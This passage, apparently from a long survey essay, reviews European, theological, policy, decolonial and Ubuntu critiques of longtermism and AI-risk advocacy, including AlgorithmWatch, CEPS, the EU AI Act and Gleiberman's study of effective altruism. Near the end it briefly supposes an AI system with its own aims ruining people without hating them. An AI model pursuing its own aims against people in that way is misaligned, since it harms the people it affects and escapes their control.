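He compares longtermist sums to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying mostly unknown quantities, so its result looks more precise than it is. He also draws a comparison with Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who predicts the fall of an empire and shortens the dark age that follows. Seldon's equations work only because the novels are fiction. A writer in the Spanish magazine Telos similarly calls the very long term an imponderable, and Fritz adds that people working for the distant future get no feedback to help them learn from their mistakes.

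Greaves and MacAskill have a good reply, at least for extinction. Most effects fade or become untraceable, but extinction is permanent. If everyone dies in 2060, we can predict without a theory of history that nobody will be alive in 4060. The uncertainty is then about whether spending on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe in the next few decades. Wenzlhuemer's objection is much stronger against attempts to lock in good values or institutions for thousands of years because, as he says, moral ideas change, and our descendants may not share our conception of a good life.

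Avoiding extinction in 2060 does not guarantee a long future. Wenzlhuemer relies on Thorstad's objection about persistent risk. Leicht puts it more plainly, arguing that saving the world today is not worth an unbelievable amount if it will probably end soon anyway. Thorstad's constant 10 per cent risk leaves 10¹¹ future lives, of which Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save about a million, at $1,000 each. The astronomical figures disappear, but AI safety spending still beats bednets, which save a life for $4,000, though only by a factor of four and only if one accepts Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what the money can achieve.

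Wenzlhuemer also overstates his case when he says that the child who would have died of malaria is almost worthless in this calculation. She counts as much as anyone else, but future people outnumber her, so the calculation favors them.

Wenzlhuemer then turns to Claude's Constitution, the AI company Anthropic's published statement of values for its model. Askell was its primary author, and it drew on comments from MacAskill. Wenzlhuemer argues that it covers catastrophic risks in detail but has no comparable account of the well-being of people alive now. The second claim is too strong, because the document also discusses helping users and caring about their well-being, though it does give high priority to avoiding catastrophe.

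### Theological objections

Müller wrote his critique for feinschwarz, a German-language theological magazine. He thinks longtermists have turned an uncertain future into a story of progress that would astonish even Hegel. In that story, industrial modernity leads to a present on the edge of an abyss, and then to a radiant future where humanity transcends itself. He counters with the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, who wrote that the future remains dark. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez (2026), in *El apocalipsis*, also sees old religious images in current stories of the end of the world. He recalls Martin Heidegger's remark that only a god could save us from the rule of technology, and hears something similar from Silicon Valley magnates. The religious origins of such stories might explain why they appeal to people without making the forecasts in them false.

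Müller's moral argument begins from solidarity with people who are suffering and dying now, above all the poor. In his view, longtermists wrongly put a speculative future ahead of these people. His main example is the 2013 dissertation of the American philosopher Nick Beckstead. In a famous thought experiment, Singer asks whether we would save a child drowning in a pond. Müller writes that Beckstead openly recommends letting the child drown if it comes from the Global South.

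Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", because people in rich countries produce more innovation and economic growth. He did not advise anyone to abandon a child they could save, but a donor who followed him would choose the child in the rich country whenever she could save only one, and Müller's Christian premises rule that out. Effective altruists have not always reasoned this way. Fritz ends his essay with an earlier passage by Ord, who predicted that people in later ages would be shocked by moral theories that gave global poverty no central place.

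Müller also accuses longtermists of playing down climate change, because they do not count a disaster that kills millions or even billions as existential if humanity can recover. He adds that scientists are largely certain about climate change and its effects but have no comparable certainty about the risks of AI. In *The Threat of Longtermism*, published in a Slovak philosophy journal, Hicks and Janus (2023) ask whether ecological catastrophe should count as an existential risk. Longtermists can answer that a less certain danger may still deserve more money if it would be much worse and few people are working on it. That answer again relies on expected-value reasoning, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that people already dying should be helped first.

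Some responses to longtermism start from Christian premises. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener 2021), written at the University of Zurich, asks how seriously a follower of Thomas Aquinas should take human extinction. The published version, *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (Riedener 2022), concludes that driving ourselves extinct would be a complete failure to fulfil our God-given nature and a radical form of hubris. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* calls on the Catholic Church to take up the subject too, and suggests that a Christian imagination could help people feel connected to their descendants.

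Müller could agree with both. Riedener gives believers grounds to treat extinction as a grave evil without counting future lives, and so gives them no formula for ranking it against hunger. The theological objection gives anyone who shares its premises good reason to reject the ranking, but no reason to stop fearing extinction.

### English-speaking critics read on the continent

Many objections that circulate in Europe come from people trained in the United States. Émile Torres, an American and a former longtermist, was a doctoral student in Hanover in 2023, when the German news site netzpolitik.org published Menhard's interview with them, *An odd and peculiar ideology*. Fritz, Müller and Wenzlhuemer all cite Torres, so the similar complaints in their essays are not independent judgements.

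Like Fritz, Torres says that utilitarians treat people as containers for value, and prefers the Kantian view that each person is an end. Torres adds that longtermists think only of producing more value and ignore other responses to it, such as cherishing, protecting and sustaining it. Torres sees two practical dangers. Concern for an immense future can make any disaster that humanity survives look trivial, and Torres quotes Bostrom's description of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century as "mere ripples". A longtermist who thinks utopia is within reach may also be willing to kill to secure it, as members of earlier utopian movements were. The first danger is a fair inference from the way longtermists rank outcomes. The second is a prediction about fanatics, for which Torres offers historical parallels but no case of a longtermist who killed for the cause.

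Alice Crary, an American philosopher at the New School in New York, works in a tradition critical of utilitarianism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she rejects the assumption that anyone can measure well-being from a detached "point of view of the universe". She argues that one has to know the history of the institutions that dispossessed an Indigenous people to recognise what is wrong in how that people is treated. Someone who looks only at quantities of well-being will miss the injustice and may strengthen the institutions that caused it. She finds the same defect in MacAskill's and Ord's discussions of climate change, which cover clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements but hardly consider changing the economic system.

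Crary goes further than Singer, who wants longtermists to return to present poverty but keeps the utilitarian framework. She thinks philosophers should dissolve the puzzles of population ethics, including whether adding happy people makes the world better. Effective altruists reply that their method allows them to study social movements and use sociological evidence. Crary answers that their detached standpoint prevents this. Her answer goes too far, because a person can learn the history of a dispossession and then compare remedies impartially. Her criticism of what longtermists have so far written about the climate is more persuasive. However, if the question about adding happy people is empty, she cannot say that extinction would be bad because future happy people would be lost, and would need a reason closer to Jonas's.

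In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) traced longtermism to the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, which Bostrom joined as a graduate student, and described how people who made fortunes in technology later funded its institutes. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave $650 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Crary concluded that longtermism lets AI companies present the race to build human-level AI as philanthropy. She brought the argument to the Netherlands in April 2026, at a public event with Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht.

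The money may explain the theory's prominence, but it has no bearing on whether the premises are true. Crary herself says that Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research, which would not benefit the companies. She also doubts that language models will become agents, because she thinks an agent must be able to question an impulse before acting on it. A system could do great harm without that capacity, and companies already sell language-model systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

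Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher at Osnabrück, makes a political accusation similar to Crary's. According to Patrick Mokre's review of the same name, Mühlhoff's 2025 book *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* argues that transhumanism and longtermism connect the AI industry to the Trump administration through shared anti-democratic convictions. Crary, however, observes that Trump's second term has brought a shift towards the longtermists' opponents, who see no danger in AI. The page *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*, from the Berlin conference re:publica, introduces him with the question of how to keep apocalyptic scenarios from distracting us from the harm AI does now. Policy groups such as AlgorithmWatch share this worry.

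### Continental philosophers who accept part of the case

Other philosophers on the continent think the objections fail or apply only to the extreme version. In Spain, Dayrón Terán Pintos examined the main objections to longtermism in *La importancia del futuro lejano* (2024) and judged none of them decisive. Terán (2025) considers whether future individuals might count for less than present ones. He distinguishes a discount that grows with time from a single discount for everyone not yet alive, under which people a hundred years from now would count for less than we do but as much as people who live later. He also extends longtermist concern to animals and other sentient beings.

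On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, a single reduction in the weight a donor gives future people would put bednets ahead only if each future person then counted for less than one four-thousandth of a present one. On their main estimate, the reduction would have to be even larger.

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener agrees that existing arguments for discounting are either unjustified or too weak to block the longtermist conclusion. He argues instead that we have reason to care less about people in the far future because caring about them as much as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this defeats at least the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should probably still do much more for the far future than we do now.

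Sven Nyholm, then at Utrecht, also appeals to meaning in support of future people. He thinks actions can be "anti-meaningful", the opposite of meaningful, and applies the idea to ways of living today that lead to avoidable suffering and early deaths after we die. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity gives a political reason for looking ahead. He thinks politics differs from mere management because it tries to govern the less visible future, where the most important things are at stake.

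*Longtermist political philosophy*, by Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt, who teaches at Groningen, is the most relevant defence against the fear that longtermism is undemocratic. They find that values such as justice, equality, freedom and democracy each conflict with longtermism less clearly than they first seem to. Some of these values may even support it independently. For example, a citizen could oppose a permanent tyranny because it would deny freedom to every later generation, without calculating anyone's well-being.

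Leicht had spent three months in 2022 on a research project at an organisation close to effective altruism. He ends his seminar by recommending careers and projects that reduce existential risks and also do good soon in many possible futures. He advises particular caution when a calculation implies that someone should break a widely shared norm or give up helping people now.

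## European policy researchers' objection that the framing misdirects AI regulation

Policy researchers in Berlin and Brussels are less interested in whether unborn people have moral claims than in how arguments about those claims affect lawmakers. Legislators have limited time, staff and money. If they spend these on the risk that a machine might one day destroy humanity, they may neglect the systems that already sort job applications, advise doctors and help public offices make decisions. Someone can hold this view and still believe that AI could cause extinction.

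### AlgorithmWatch's case for accountability

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated systems, published the fullest version of the objection, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, agree that we should try to leave future people a decent world, and are willing to borrow forecasting methods. But they refuse to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of debate. They also reject longtermism, by which they mean the strong version.

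Their first complaint is about "technological determinism". MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that the cognitive work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, and infer that life could go on as usual only if several technical trends nearly stopped. Loi and colleagues object that such forecasts become fixed assumptions, so governments ask how to align a superintelligence with human values when they should first ask which systems they want, who should build them and under what limits. This is a fair criticism of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has treated AGI as an engineering problem his company knows how to solve. It is much less fair to Yudkowsky, whom they also call a determinist. They cite his 2023 article in *Time*, but there he urged governments to shut AI development down, which would make no sense if he thought AGI was inevitable.

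The second complaint is false precision. We can measure a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it many times, but the probability of human-level AI by 2030 comes from expert opinion. Loi and colleagues think longtermists treat the two alike, then multiply the guess by an almost unlimited number of future lives. They also suspect the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. For example, human rights violations might erode democracy, which might weaken cooperation between states and leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say longtermists give it far less attention, though they admit that the bias needs empirical research. A longtermist could accept the point, since Greaves and MacAskill already count permanent authoritarian rule among the dangers. But "about as plausible"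 is itself a rough estimate of probability, so AlgorithmWatch also has to make such estimates.

Finally, Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of an illusion of neutrality. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so a policy aimed at preventing it can seem apolitical. Dignity and justice are hard to include in the same calculation, and the view that benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh a violation of basic rights is ruled out before the debate begins. They conclude that research on present harms and research on long-term safety could in theory help each other, but that in practice one framework will always override the other.

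That conclusion holds only for a regulator who adopts strong longtermism. A regulator who followed Shulman and Thornley and counted only people alive today would treat an AI catastrophe as one large risk among several, and could also support measures that serve both purposes, such as independent audits and mandatory accident reporting.

Loi and colleagues theorize that companies like the longtermist framing because the danger it describes never costs investors anything. If AI remains controllable, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. This reasoning holds for the danger itself but not for rules to prevent it, because a company loses money straight away if it has to test a model before release or delay it.

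Their most detailed example of political influence is American. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. They don't say what Katz persuaded Heinrich to do or trace a comparable route into a European law.

Their alternative is easier to assess. AlgorithmWatch develops fundamental rights impact assessments, structured methods for identifying whose rights a system could harm. It also studied how language models handled regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. It found that safeguards against misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates, a problem that estimating the chance of extinction would not have uncovered.

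### CEPS and the discount rate

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, made a similar complaint in January 2024, weeks after negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the European Union's AI Act. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) explains that officials assess a proposed law by comparing its costs and benefits over time with those of doing nothing, and that they discount later effects, partly because those effects may never happen. CEPS argues that longtermists set the discount rate at zero, so the huge number of future people forces policymakers to think only about avoiding the worst case.

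CEPS conflates several kinds of discounting. Longtermists refuse only to discount well-being over time. They can still discount money, and weighting outcomes by probability already accounts for the chance that a benefit never arrives. CEPS also places extinction by AI in "the very far future", but most people who fear it are worried about this century. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a death thirty years from now still counts for about 41 per cent as much as a death today, so ordinary discounting would weaken the case for prevention without removing it.

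CEPS is wrong that longtermists overlook other existential threats such as pandemics. Ord estimated their probability, and Greaves and MacAskill calculated what spending on them would achieve. CEPS argues more convincingly that a government that stopped AI development would lose AI's possible help in cutting carbon emissions, tracking infectious diseases and speeding up medical research. A full assessment should include these benefits, some of which might themselves prevent catastrophes. How much weight they deserve depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and CEPS offers no estimate.

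CEPS further claims that longtermists want the opposite of the AI Act's concrete rules, but it names no longtermist who opposed those rules.

### Influence on the AI Act

In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, alluded to the risk of human extinction from AI. CEPS noted with relief that the warning did not reach the Act and that EU regulators did not seem to have been swayed. CEPS believes the distraction claim, but this observation is evidence against it. While talk of extinction was at its height in Brussels, the negotiators kept the rules on systems used in areas such as hiring, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They also added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act's preamble lists both loss of control and harmful bias among the risks such models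 may pose.

Officials enforcing EU AI rules must also choose which risks to pursue first. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, the regulatory news service MLex described effective altruism as one of several influences competing to set those priorities. The headline shows that people who follow Brussels regulation take the possibility seriously, but not that effective altruism is shaping enforcement.

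Critics can find better evidence in the code of practice that independent experts completed in July 2025 to help developers of the largest models comply with the Act. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks to assess. The final code names four that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is no longer on the main list. The experts did put extreme dangers first, but effective altruists need not be the reason, since governments were worried about weapons and cyberattacks long before the movement existed, and other parts of the Act deal with discrimination in hiring.

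### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction stories reduce public concern about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. After fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance, Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and asked how worried they were about various dangers.

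Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whatever they had read. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Worrying more about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about others.

The results weaken the claim that the public is being distracted, but AlgorithmWatch and CEPS are mainly worried about lawmakers. People can worry about several risks at once, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time, and hearings on superintelligence leave less of it for hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage, and they included nobody from continental Europe. Researchers could test the claim about lawmakers by comparing how committees and regulators divided their hearings, staff and budgets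 before and after 2023.

### Gleiberman's two versions of effective altruism

In April 2023, Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, made a more damaging accusation, that effective altruists had misled the public about what they wanted. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the movement has always had one version for the public, about global poverty, and another for its core members, about AI safety and extinction. The core version, on this account, continues the agenda that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists set out around 2000. Both versions use the same words with different meanings. Newcomers take "impartiality" to mean that a child in Malawi counts as much as a child in Belgium, while core members mainly take it to mean that people born in a million years count as much as people alive today.

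Gleiberman followed the movement's websites and forums for four years without taking part or interviewing members, because she expected interviews to be less candid. She collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. In one from 2011, a leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty, discussed plans for the careers charity that became 80,000 Hours. This person wrote that the new charity should talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning existential risk. In 2015 Yudkowsky insisted that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. Jonas Vollmer, a leading organiser in Switzerland and Germany, said in 2018 that his fundraising group prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for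 poverty charities.

The personal connections also began early. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. The Centre for Effective Altruism later drew its recruitment strategy as a funnel, with a wide audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

Gleiberman's companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), calls the movement a Trojan horse for transhumanism. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to win public support by focusing on safety and fairness. She argues that admitting AI is dangerous protects the project of building it, much as a small dose of a disease protects against the disease. Bostrom, for instance, said that never developing machine intelligence would be "a huge tragedy". Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30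 million in 2017 in the name of safety, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off an industry-wide race. If Gleiberman is right, legislators who consult effective altruists about AI safety are getting advice from people who want the technology built.

Her texts show that several founders cared about extinction from the beginning and that some deliberately emphasized poverty first. They do not show how common this was, because she quotes selected passages without counting how many leaders shared the view, and lists individual AI grants without comparing them with the money that went to health and poverty. She also treats most members who put poverty first as "grassroots" supporters outside the core, which makes them hard to use as counterexamples, though she grants that some committed insiders still put poverty first. Her claim that effective altruists oppose halting AI was too general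 even when she published it, since Yudkowsky had called for a shutdown only weeks earlier. She does not doubt that members are sincere, and she shares the worry that emerging technologies are dangerous, so her thesis is a reason to check who is giving advice rather than to dismiss the danger.

Members, some of whom Gleiberman quotes, answer in different ways. One who joined because of malaria charities took several years to accept longtermism but never felt tricked, because the movement had always asked people to follow the argument to whichever cause does the most good. Jan Kulveit, who leads a European summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, was happy with the priority given to AI but thought the gap between public and private messages somewhat resembled a conspiracy or a church. Guides for local groups now warn organisers that someone who came because of global poverty may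 feel misled by an event about AI.

A defender can also say that the ambiguity is in the idea itself. Anyone trying to do the most good will choose bednets if she thinks we can't influence the far future, and AI safety if she thinks we can. That is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't excuse a leader's advice in 2011 to give the public one message and insiders another.

The American philosopher Sebo (2024) discusses a related charge, that effective altruism is "esoteric", meaning that it works best when not everyone openly pursues its ultimate aim. He thinks this is partly true, because doing the most good requires people to work towards more immediate aims. This need not involve deception, since a charity can openly explain why its staff concentrate on one disease. Concealing the ultimate aim from donors is harder to defend.

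### Grba, and the scandals at FTX and OpenAI

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that nobody has a definition of intelligence precise enough to measure progress towards superintelligence. He adds that its arrival would be a unique event, so forecasts can't be checked against past cases. He therefore thinks most research on existential risk from AI has no legitimacy in policymaking. He also notes that leading AI companies warn about AGI and then suggest that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. Such a rule would protect them from competitors while much of their own work stayed secret.

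The point about licences is useful to legislators whether or not they believe in the danger. The argument about forecasts is too broad, because by the same reasoning governments would have had to ignore the first warnings about nuclear winter. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and later worked in Bonn, has replied to this sort of dismissal. He argues that new technological dangers are likely to be rare and hard to study, so data will be scarce and some speculation is unavoidable. Scientists who raise the alarm may damage their reputations, he adds, which discourages others, yet ignoring a real catastrophe would be enormously harmful. His argument justifies investigating a danger, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on it, and no regulator has the budget to act on every alarming speculation.

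Grba presents the November 2022 collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX as effective altruism in practice. A New York court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in 2024. Gleiberman, who published five months after the collapse, lists FTX and Open Philanthropy among the funders that had together put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety and related organisations. The scandal confirmed both writers' existing suspicion about money, whereas Leicht used it to show how expected-value reasoning goes wrong.

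CEPS paid more attention to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. CEPS saw the episode as proof of a deep split between "doomers" and "boomers" and as a warning to governments still drafting their laws, though the board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it. The main text of AlgorithmWatch's paper mentions neither FTX's collapse nor Altman's dismissal, so its objections don't depend on either.

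## Objections from African, Latin American and Indigenous thinkers

Writers from Africa, Latin America and Indigenous nations often begin by asking who gets to say what would be a disaster for humanity, whereas policy researchers in Berlin and Brussels mostly argue about which dangers from AI lawmakers should deal with first. Many of these writers contribute to the decolonial critique, the argument that ideas presented as universal carry over the power relations of colonial rule. Its objections rest on different premises, and some concern AI risk itself while others concern only the effective-altruist movement. Many of the best-known critics work in North America or Europe, so their views can't be assumed to represent opinion in the regions they write about.

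### Who decides what humanity should become

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to humanity's potential, so anyone who applies it needs a view of what humanity should become. His view was transhumanist. He called one class of disasters "crunches", in which people survive but never reach a posthuman condition. A peaceful farming civilisation that lasted a million years without advanced technology would therefore count as a catastrophe. According to the research review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge, thought most people alive today were unlikely to share Bostrom's ideal.

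Some Brazilian thinkers question the word "humanity". The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, who both work in Rio de Janeiro, recommend asking who says "we" in any statement about the end of the world, and whom the word includes. In *Ideas to Postpone the End of the World* (2019), Ailton Krenak, an Indigenous leader from the valley of the Rio Doce, describes humanity as a club that colonisers pressed other peoples to join, and that still treats those who live closest to rivers and forests as less than full members. Krenak is not writing about AI, and his main example of destruction is the 2015 collapse of a mining dam, which poured waste into the river that his people call their grandfather.

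Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, make the harshest version of the accusation. Writing in Canada, they argue that the popular literature on human extinction comes from a wish to secure "white futures" rather than general concern for the future. Among other examples, they cite a chapter by the American economist Robin Hanson in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Hanson wrote that if only a hundred people survived a disaster, they would be too few to run an industrial society and might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. He therefore suggested stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would need the discipline to wait there until it was safe to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour so that white society could regenerate.

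In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replied that he meant to hire such people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He also asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness. He is right to reject the charge of slavery, since he had not mentioned force and had suggested rotating people in and out of the refuge. A smaller criticism still holds, which is that he assumed the survivors' descendants should return to farming and then industry, and wanted foragers for their skills without asking what future they would choose.

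A longtermist could accept all this and still fear AI. Even if "existential catastrophe" meant only the death of everyone, and not the loss of a posthuman future, a machine that might kill everyone would still threaten one. The objection does more damage to the belief that failing to build superintelligence would also be a tragedy, so someone who gives up the transhumanist ideal loses a reason to build it.

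### Peoples whose world has already ended

Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover. He calls a risk terminal if they cannot, and existential only if it is also global. He gives genocide as an example of a local terminal risk, adding that it "happened to several Indian nations".

Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that no event in recorded history could meet this standard, which they find callous. They also argue that genocide satisfies Bostrom's definition, because its perpetrators want to eliminate some ways of being human for good, which would permanently limit what humanity can be. That argument works for a murderous regime that rules the whole world, a case Bostrom already includes, but it is less convincing when other peoples survive and remain free.

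The charge of callousness depends on how the classification is used. Bostrom could put genocide in a separate category and still think it just as urgent. The ranking comes from adding up future lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million saves an expected million lives, as many as certainly preventing the murder of a million people. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the reduction would have to be one in 8,000 to save as many. Neither calculation includes the loss of a people's language and way of life.

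Schuster and Woods also accuse existential-risk researchers of ignoring relevant work. Bostrom complained in 2013 that an academic database search had found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods tried a similar search in March 2020 and found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. Scholars had written a great deal about how people come to destroy one another, but under a different heading from Bostrom's.

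For many Indigenous writers, conquest was already the end of a world. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro argue this in *The Ends of the World*, and *On Wor(l)ds and Pandemics* applies the idea to smallpox, which destroyed the society of the Taino, the first Indigenous people to face the European invasion of the Americas. Europeans could regard the disease as a local epidemic, but for the Taino it was global. Krenak recalls being asked in 2018 how Indigenous people would cope with Brazil's new political situation, and answering that they had been resisting for five hundred years and that he was worried about the whites.

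Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher who works in Michigan, makes a similar argument about climate change. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, he argues that stories about a coming climate apocalypse can erase peoples who have already been through one. *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (Whyte, 2019) describes how the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles south in the nineteenth century, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adjust rapidly to a different climate and ecosystem. Whyte said on the podcast For The Wild that his ancestors would have found today's landscape as dystopian as many Hollywood films. The literary scholar Grace Dillon, who coined the term "Indigenous futurisms", likewise writes of adapting in a "post–Native Apocalypse world" (quoted in Literary Hub's *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous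 Futurism*).

This history shows that people have lost their worlds to a technologically stronger power before. It also shows that communities can preserve knowledge through a collapse, which matters for disasters that leave survivors. But it does not make extinction less likely or less bad, because the Potawatomi have living descendants and an extinct humanity would have none. The conquest of the Americas also lends some support to the argument about AI. Europeans with better weapons and their own aims destroyed whole societies without setting out to kill everyone, partly through diseases they did not understand. An AI system with its own aims might likewise ruin people without hating them, though the comparison does not show that anyone will build such a system.

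Indigenous accounts of the end of the world also differ. Topash-Caldwell (2020), in *Beam Us Up, Bgwëthnėnė*, retells a Potawatomi story in which the end is still to come. A being called Bgwëthnėnė will lift the people to the clouds somewhere beyond Earth, and lower them again once the Earth has healed, to learn how to live. Like the future Bostrom hopes for, the story involves space travel, but the people return home instead of settling the galaxy.

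Political theorists disagree about whether anyone should use apocalyptic language. *Apocalypse from Below* (2024) places Mitchell and Chaudhury among the green thinkers who believe that it encourages authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis. Other theorists want to reclaim the idea of apocalypse for oppressed people. Chipato and Chandler, writing in Britain, warn that alternative decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future can fall back into the modern patterns of discipline and governance they were meant to escape.

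### Ubuntu and the longtermist sum

Ubuntu is a moral idea common in southern Africa, often expressed in the proverb that a person is a person through other persons. Someone who has ubuntu treats others with compassion and respect, and becomes fully a person by living well among them. Philosophers who start from this idea care about dignity and relationships, which are not quantities to maximise.

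Metz, in *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility*, uses ideas of this kind to argue against designing machines that seek the greatest total well-being. Thaddeus Metz trained at Cornell and works at the University of Pretoria, and the essay is a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He has four reasons:

- **Dignity.** Each person has a worth that demands respect, so a designer may not let a machine use anyone merely as a means to a greater total. Some African thinkers derive this worth from a life force given by God and others from membership of a community.
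- **Group rights.** A machine that counts only well-being does not adequately respect the rights of groups.
- **Family first.** Relatives have a stronger claim on us than strangers, and an impartial machine would ignore this.
- **Self-sacrifice.** Utilitarianism forbids helping others when helping oneself would do more good. If a woman with ten years to live could die to save a stranger with nine, a utilitarian would have to tell her not to. Metz finds that implausible.

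Metz thinks that any long-standing philosophical tradition probably contains some insight, and he expects his objections to appeal to people outside Africa, especially elsewhere in the Global South. He does not treat the popularity of these values among Africans as a reason to give Africans machines that follow them, because majorities can be wrong, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery. Some scholars doubt that his moral theory is fully African, because he leaves out the religious and metaphysical beliefs on which much African morality depends.

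Metz's examples are self-driving cars, nursing robots, weapons and mining machines, which he treats as tools, holding their designers responsible for what the tools do. In this chapter he therefore objects to utilitarianism, not to the claim that AI is dangerous. The calculating machine Bostrom imagines also pursues one goal without respecting anybody, so Metz and Bostrom could agree that nobody should build it.

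Nyamudo (2026), a philosopher at the University of South Africa, argues from relational ethics in *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* that people not yet born already belong to the community and influence what it does, so they have the same dignity as the living. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Clark Wolf. Thomas lives alone on an island with a renewable resource and knows that after his death one person after another will live there. He can live comfortably and leave the next inhabitant the same chance, or use up the resource, enjoy himself more and ensure that nobody after him survives. Nyamudo thinks the second choice is plainly selfish.

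He applies this to governments that postpone concern for the future until they have dealt with war and poverty. He argues that they may never finish, since the United States is rich and still has poor people. He wants African states to conserve resources now, and to make land and housing affordable so that the next generation does not inherit destitution. He also argues that South Africa should not discourage poor people from having children.

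Like longtermists, Nyamudo cares about the unborn, but the duty he describes is to leave later people enough to meet their basic needs. If the expected number of future people rose a thousandfold, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the good done by AI safety spending would rise a thousandfold too, but a duty to respect each person's dignity does not imply such an increase. On Nyamudo's view, extinction could still be wrong, because it would end a community that includes the dead, the living and the unborn.

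His argument contains a tension. He holds that identifying with others means knowing them, and that genuine communal relationships take a long time to form, but nobody can know a person who will be born in ten thousand years. He could reply that belonging to the community is enough for dignity, even without acquaintance, but he would then need to say how far the community extends. Ernest-Marie Mbonda, who has posts in Cameroon and Canada, identifies the same difficulty in *Thoughts on our Obligations to Future Generations* (2022), which separates the question of how far into the future "future generations" extends from the question of whether we owe them anything.

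Ubuntu also has critics within African philosophy. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a paper in which Mensah and van Wynsberghe use African feminism to examine Ubuntu's limits in debates about sustainable AI instead of treating it as wholly virtuous.

### Workers, data and the language of catastrophe

Other writers accuse people who warn about future AI of hiding what companies are doing now. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who works in Dublin, argued in 2020 that technology companies were repeating in Africa what colonial governments had done by force. She said the companies bring in systems that suit Western conditions and present them as solutions to social problems. This makes it harder for local products to develop and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure.

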